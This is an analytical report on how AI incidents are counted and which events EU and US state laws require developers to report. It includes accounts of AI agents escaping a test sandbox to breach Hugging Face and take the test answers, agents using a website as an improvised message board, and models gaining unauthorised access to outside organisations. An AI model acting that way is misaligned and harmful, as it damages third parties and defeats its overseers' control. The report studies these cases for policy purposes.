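Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report that journalists often quote, has taken its incident figures from the AI Incident Database in recent editions. Its yearly total is therefore a count of records that volunteers and editors have added, mostly from news stories, and those records include cases of misuse.

The OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which opened to the public in 2023, draws on news reports. According to Ledford, a commercial service called Event Registry gathers news from around the world, and its software groups the reports into incidents and classifies the harms automatically. Each incident takes its headline and summary from the report whose publisher has the most web traffic. The Monitor includes hazards as well as incidents, so its count can rise without anyone being hurt. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of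 the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that including an article does not mean endorsing it.

The Monitor's monthly total has been rising. To see what such a rise can mean, Mengesha and colleagues searched the Monitor for the same chatbot harms they had looked for in the AI Incident Database, and compared the results with their estimates.

| Chatbots and self-harm in the United States | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
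|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD Monitor | 8 | 77 | Almost 10 times |
| Individual cases after removing duplicates and composites | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Matching records in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
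| Harmful share of conversations | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

The researchers estimate that harmful conversations increased much less than the almost tenfold rise in the Monitor's counts, and that a person who sought support from a chatbot became less likely to get a harmful response. These estimates are rough. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty, they put the probability that harm per conversation had fallen while use grew at 58.6%, and the probability that the risk was escalating at 9.8%. The remaining 31.6% was too unclear to classify. The raw counts alone cannot show whether harm per conversation rose or fell, because they do not include the number of conversations.

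Incident counts leave out exposure, the number of opportunities for harm. Without it, no one can tell whether a product has more incidents because it is more dangerous or because more people use it. *Whose Risks Count?* links OpenAI to more incidents than any company except Alphabet in its sample of firms registered with the US securities regulator. OpenAI's products could be unusually harmful, or the count could simply reflect how many people use ChatGPT.

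Press attention distorts the counts too. Ledford searched the Monitor for US incidents affecting workers between January 2023 and August 2024 and found 600, with 6,744 news reports. They were concentrated in arts and entertainment, and he notes that some stories, such as the Hollywood strikes, received heavy coverage regardless of how much AI harm the industry's workers faced. The Monitor marked 35% of the 600 as future threats, compared with 25% of all its incidents, so counting all 600 as harm to workers would considerably exaggerate the harm.

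Atherton and McGregor warn that what their database records depends on editors' capacity, press freedom and how easily people can find sources. It probably under-represents harm in private organisations or ordinary administration. Changes in editorial practice also affect the counts. If editors start to record a campaign and one of its scams separately, the total rises without any additional harm, and merging the names of two companies can change a company's count.

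Aviation, the model for AI incident tracking, has the same difficulty. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that NASA combines voluntary reports about the same event in its aviation safety system but still states that the reports cannot be used to estimate total frequency or a stable trend. The reports remain useful for learning how things go wrong.

Misuse is especially hard to turn into a rate because criminals do not disclose how often they try, and failed attacks usually go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends for AI cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could classify the trend for voice-clone fraud only by using a broad measure of the population at risk, which they call a weak substitute for the number of people fraudsters targeted. This supports separating misuse from malfunctions in statistics, but it doesn't justify leaving misuse cases out of a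 database.

### What studies of documentation found

Studies of how people document incidents suggest that better records would help, whatever a database's scope. In a 2022 poster, *Why We Need to Know More*, Turri and Dzombak compared the fields in the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and Where in the World is AI? The AI Incident Database had a start date and an end date for each incident, while the other two had only a year. A year is easier to supply for a diffuse harm, but it makes it harder to tell whether two records describe the same event. Turri and Dzombak also found that the collections relied heavily on news coverage, as Ledford notes.

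*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examines 202 privacy and ethics cases that AIAAIC recorded from 2023 and 2024. The researchers read the cases for recurring themes and identified 13 types of incident across four stages of a system's life. The sample includes both confirmed harms and risks that were under government investigation or had drawn public criticism. Developers and the organisations using AI disclosed few of the incidents, and few cases led to legal action or corrective measures.

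Many of the 202 cases resulted from poor organisational decisions or failure to comply with the law. A count of malfunctions would miss some of these, because a company can break privacy law with software that works as intended. The sample cannot show how common such cases are among all AI incidents, because the researchers chose privacy and ethics cases from a collection that already favours controversies.

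Even a broad database can encourage a narrow view of causes. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) argues that the AI Incident Database, which its founders designed mainly for product managers, risk officers and engineers, encourages users to focus on technical failures. An engineer looking for something to fix in a hiring tool, for example, may pay less attention to the employer's decision to rely on it.

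*Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026), from a US government workshop in May 2026, suggested three improvements: a mandatory repository under federal oversight, an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers, and a database of AI systems compiled before anything goes wrong. The database would be particularly useful for diffuse harms. If it showed which employers used a recruitment system, researchers would know where to look for discrimination that no applicant had noticed. It would also supply part of the missing measure of exposure, though researchers would still need to know how many applicants each system had assessed.

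## Which events the law makes reportable, and who must report them

A database can take reports from anyone, but a legal duty to report must fall on specific people or companies, and they can report only what they know. A provider is well placed to find a fault in software that misreads scans, because it hears from many hospitals and can repair the product. In the voice-cloning scam, the victim finds out first, then perhaps a bank or the police, and the company that made the software may never hear about it. A law that puts the duty on providers will therefore tend to produce better reporting of faults than of misuse, however broadly it defines an incident.

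A common argument for making AI companies report misuse is that they find it on their own services, as OpenAI did with the Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT. This argument is strong for services that a company runs itself but weak for models that people download. It supports requiring companies to report the misuse they discover, but not requiring them to know about all of it. EU law already counts its reporting deadlines from the day the company becomes aware of the incident.

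### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act uses "serious incident" for any incident or malfunction of an AI system that results, even indirectly, in one of four kinds of harm. Article 3(49), which appears with the rest of the law's opening articles in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists them:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to someone's health
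- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes recruitment and credit-scoring software, to report incidents to the authorities in the country where they happened. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means unlawful conduct that harms people's collective interests in several member states. A provider can file an incomplete report first and finish it later.

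Deployers have a smaller role. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider within 24 hours, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, its duties pass to the deployer. The deployer's role matters for the biased recruitment system because the employer may hold the hiring records while the provider holds only the software. However, an employer that never compares its hiring decisions will not identify an incident to report.

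The draft guidance, published in 2025, narrows the duty further by excluding harm from "wrong, unexpected use". The duty still covers harm from a system's intended use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Article 3(13) defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour".

None of these phrases mentions intent. A provider can foresee that a doctor will use a tool designed for adults on children, and arguably also that someone will use a voice cloner for fraud. On this reading, providers would find it harder to call a crime unexpected as it became more common. However, the draft gives no example of criminal use, so it is unclear whether the Commission would count crime as foreseeable. The draft also describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, which suggests that deliberate misuse does not count,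 because a system that does exactly what a malicious deployer wants has not deviated.

The government that tracks an ethnic minority could also be exempt from reporting because the Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The Commission's draft makes infringements of fundamental rights reportable only if they interfere significantly with people's rights "on a large scale". Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. This is almost the reverse of the approach taken by the AI Incident Database, whose editors will accept one applicant's case if the evidence is good. Under the draft, a pattern across thousands of applicants would qualify, but a single case would probably be too small to report. EU law therefore covers diffuse harm more readily than its product-safety origins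 might suggest, at least when an identifiable system discriminates.

### When the EU duty starts

The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance on Article 73. The Commission consulted on a draft until 7 November 2025, and the guidance still seems to be a draft. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, listed it as one after the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, in July 2026.

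Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 and seems to be in force. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, the Omnibus postponed the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which regulate high-risk systems. Article 73 is in a later chapter, and another legal briefing, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that whatever the Omnibus did not postpone applies from the original date.

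But the postponed sections contain the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Until then, it is unclear which providers Article 73 binds. The postponed sections also contain the deployer's duty to pass on incidents. A cautious provider might report anyway, but many reports are unlikely before 2028, and a low number would not show that high-risk systems are safe.

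### General-purpose models with "systemic risk"

Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Commission has also published a reporting template. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason for companies not to report.

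"Systemic risk" here refers to large-scale risks that come from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, not to diffuse harm. A sudden cyberattack by such a model could be a systemic risk. Article 55 would not cover a small company's hiring software, even if it caused diffuse harm by discriminating against applicants for years.

The meaning of "serious incident" is also less settled for models. Article 3(49) defines the term only for AI systems, according to the Commission's draft guidance, which refers model providers to a code of practice and separate guidelines. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the Commission has clarified that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

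### Three American state laws

Fischer and Presta note that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report when their AI agents break out of a test and attack someone. Three states have laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones.

| Law | Start date | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
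| New York, RAISE Act | Beginning of 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Beginning of 2027 | 72 hours |

All three put the duty on the developer of the model. In Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, the lawyers' starting point is that the three laws define a "critical safety incident" identically. California's version has four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
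2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first category covers attacks on an AI system, and the second is the main way misuse becomes reportable. California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime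 without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

A terrorist who used a model to build a weapon and killed 60 people would therefore cause a reportable incident, even if the model had worked perfectly. A criminal who set an agent to commit fraud and left it alone could also cause one if the losses passed $1 billion, because the listed crimes include theft by deception. A fraudster who directs each call would probably fall outside the definition however much money they stole, because a human is overseeing the crime. The state laws thus cover deliberate misuse in principle, but they exclude almost all the misuse recorded in the AI Incident Database, as well as most malfunctions, because the harm is not severe enough, regardless of anyone's intent.

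The "single incident" requirement also excludes most diffuse harm. If a model contributed to 60 deaths through unrelated conversations over a year, the developer probably would not have to count them as one incident.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was evaluating how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off safeguards that normally block this and confined the agents to a test environment without internet access. Arnold and Llerena describe how the agents escaped and took the answers to the test from Hugging Face's systems, apparently without being told to.

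Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its agents were responsible. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that an OpenAI team had noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet from the test environment. After another alert on 27 June, staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents later ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

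Even a count limited to malfunctions should probably include this incident, because it was a specific event that harmed a third party, and the agents did something OpenAI had tried to prevent. Criminal law is of little help here. Fischer and Presta point out that the main US computer-crime statute requires proof that someone intentionally gained unauthorised access.

Yet Arnold and Llerena doubt that the state definition covers the breach. Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited, so it could qualify only under the category for deceptive models. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may just have used whatever method worked. The exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, not whether the agents would deceive it. The hardest condition to meet is "materially increased catastrophic risk", because a limited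 theft of data falls far short of mass injury or $1 billion of damage. Of the three laws, only California's was in force at the time.

Their best objection is that the definition is circular. A developer has to decide whether its model was deceptive, and how much the risk has grown, before it knows whether it must report, but finding out such things is a major reason for requiring reports.

Lawyers disagree about whether the breach was reportable under the EU AI Act. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it was, but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think it arguably was not, since it caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The breach would be reportable under the Commission's broader guidance on cybersecurity breaches, but a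 company could challenge that guidance in court.

Another difficulty is that Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to Constantin, the unreleased model carried out most of the breach. The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", and a regulator could argue that the test met that description once the agents reached a real company. That argument seems weak, because OpenAI had planned to isolate the test from the outside world. But if the exemption applies, a company that must report an attack by a released model could, oddly, stay silent about the same attack by a more capable unreleased model.

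OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, from September 2026, it did not report two other incidents. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, independent researchers found that agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly. That is plausible, but OpenAI may instead have left the RubyGems incident unreported because it doubted that an attack took place.

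Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the European Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) says the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October the Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific advisers on incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

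These questions are about how the companies manage risk, so the investigation could end without settling whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Even so, OpenAI's report and the Commission's questions show that a vague duty can have some effect. But OpenAI may have preferred reporting to arguing that it was exempt because the incident was already public, and the duty may have less effect on incidents that outsiders don't discover.

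### Proposals for wider reporting

Arnold and Llerena would make reporting depend on what governments could learn from an event. Developers would report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capability in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, and security failures, even if nobody was harmed. Arnold and Llerena would keep the narrow categories for the most demanding disclosures and let companies report many other events periodically, in some cases anonymously and in aggregate. Their proposal would have covered the Hugging Face breach without a dispute over deception. It would be less useful for tracking ordinary fraud, which teaches governments little about new capabilities.

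*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) observes that existing proposals have different and sometimes conflicting aims. Some proposals widen the range of people who report. In 2024, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of CSET argued for a hybrid system in which organisations would have to report certain incidents, others involved could report voluntarily, and members of the public could submit their own reports. They later proposed that each mandatory report describe the type of incident, the harm and its severity, the technology, the people affected and the circumstances. An organisation could supply most of this whether the harm was deliberate or accidental.

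A public reporting channel matters most for misuse, because it would let victims report scams that the AI provider cannot see. California's law lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but an ordinary scam does not meet that definition.

In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recommended that the UK government start by having public bodies report incidents in their own use of AI. It also recommended that regulators help find the worst gaps in existing reporting and that the technology ministry build the capacity to monitor and respond to incidents. It named misuse among its concerns, including disinformation campaigns and attempts to develop biological weapons. Starting with public services makes sense because the government can require reports from its own departments without a new law on companies, but those departments would see little of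 this misuse. In July 2025 the UK still had no reporting mandate for general-purpose AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that only China and the EU had adopted one.

### Four events under each law

The misread scan shows that checking only one law can be misleading. The Commission's draft uses such a case to illustrate indirect harm, but for AI that is itself a medical device, Article 73 requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights. The manufacturer would report the injury under the medical-device rules instead. A general voice cloner is probably not a high-risk system, so the question of whether the voice-cloning scam was foreseeable misuse may never arise. The table assumes that the first three events involve specialised products rather than the most advanced general-purpose models, and that the EU's high-risk rules have started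 to apply.

| Event | EU Article 73 | EU Article 55 | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI misreads a scan and a patient is harmed | No, but the medical-device rules cover serious injuries | No | No |
| A fraudster clones a relative's voice | Probably not | No | No |
| Recruitment software rejects applicants by gender or ethnicity | Yes under the draft guidance, if on a large scale | No | No |
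| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No, because the agents were not a high-risk system on the market | Disputed, though OpenAI reported it | Doubtful |
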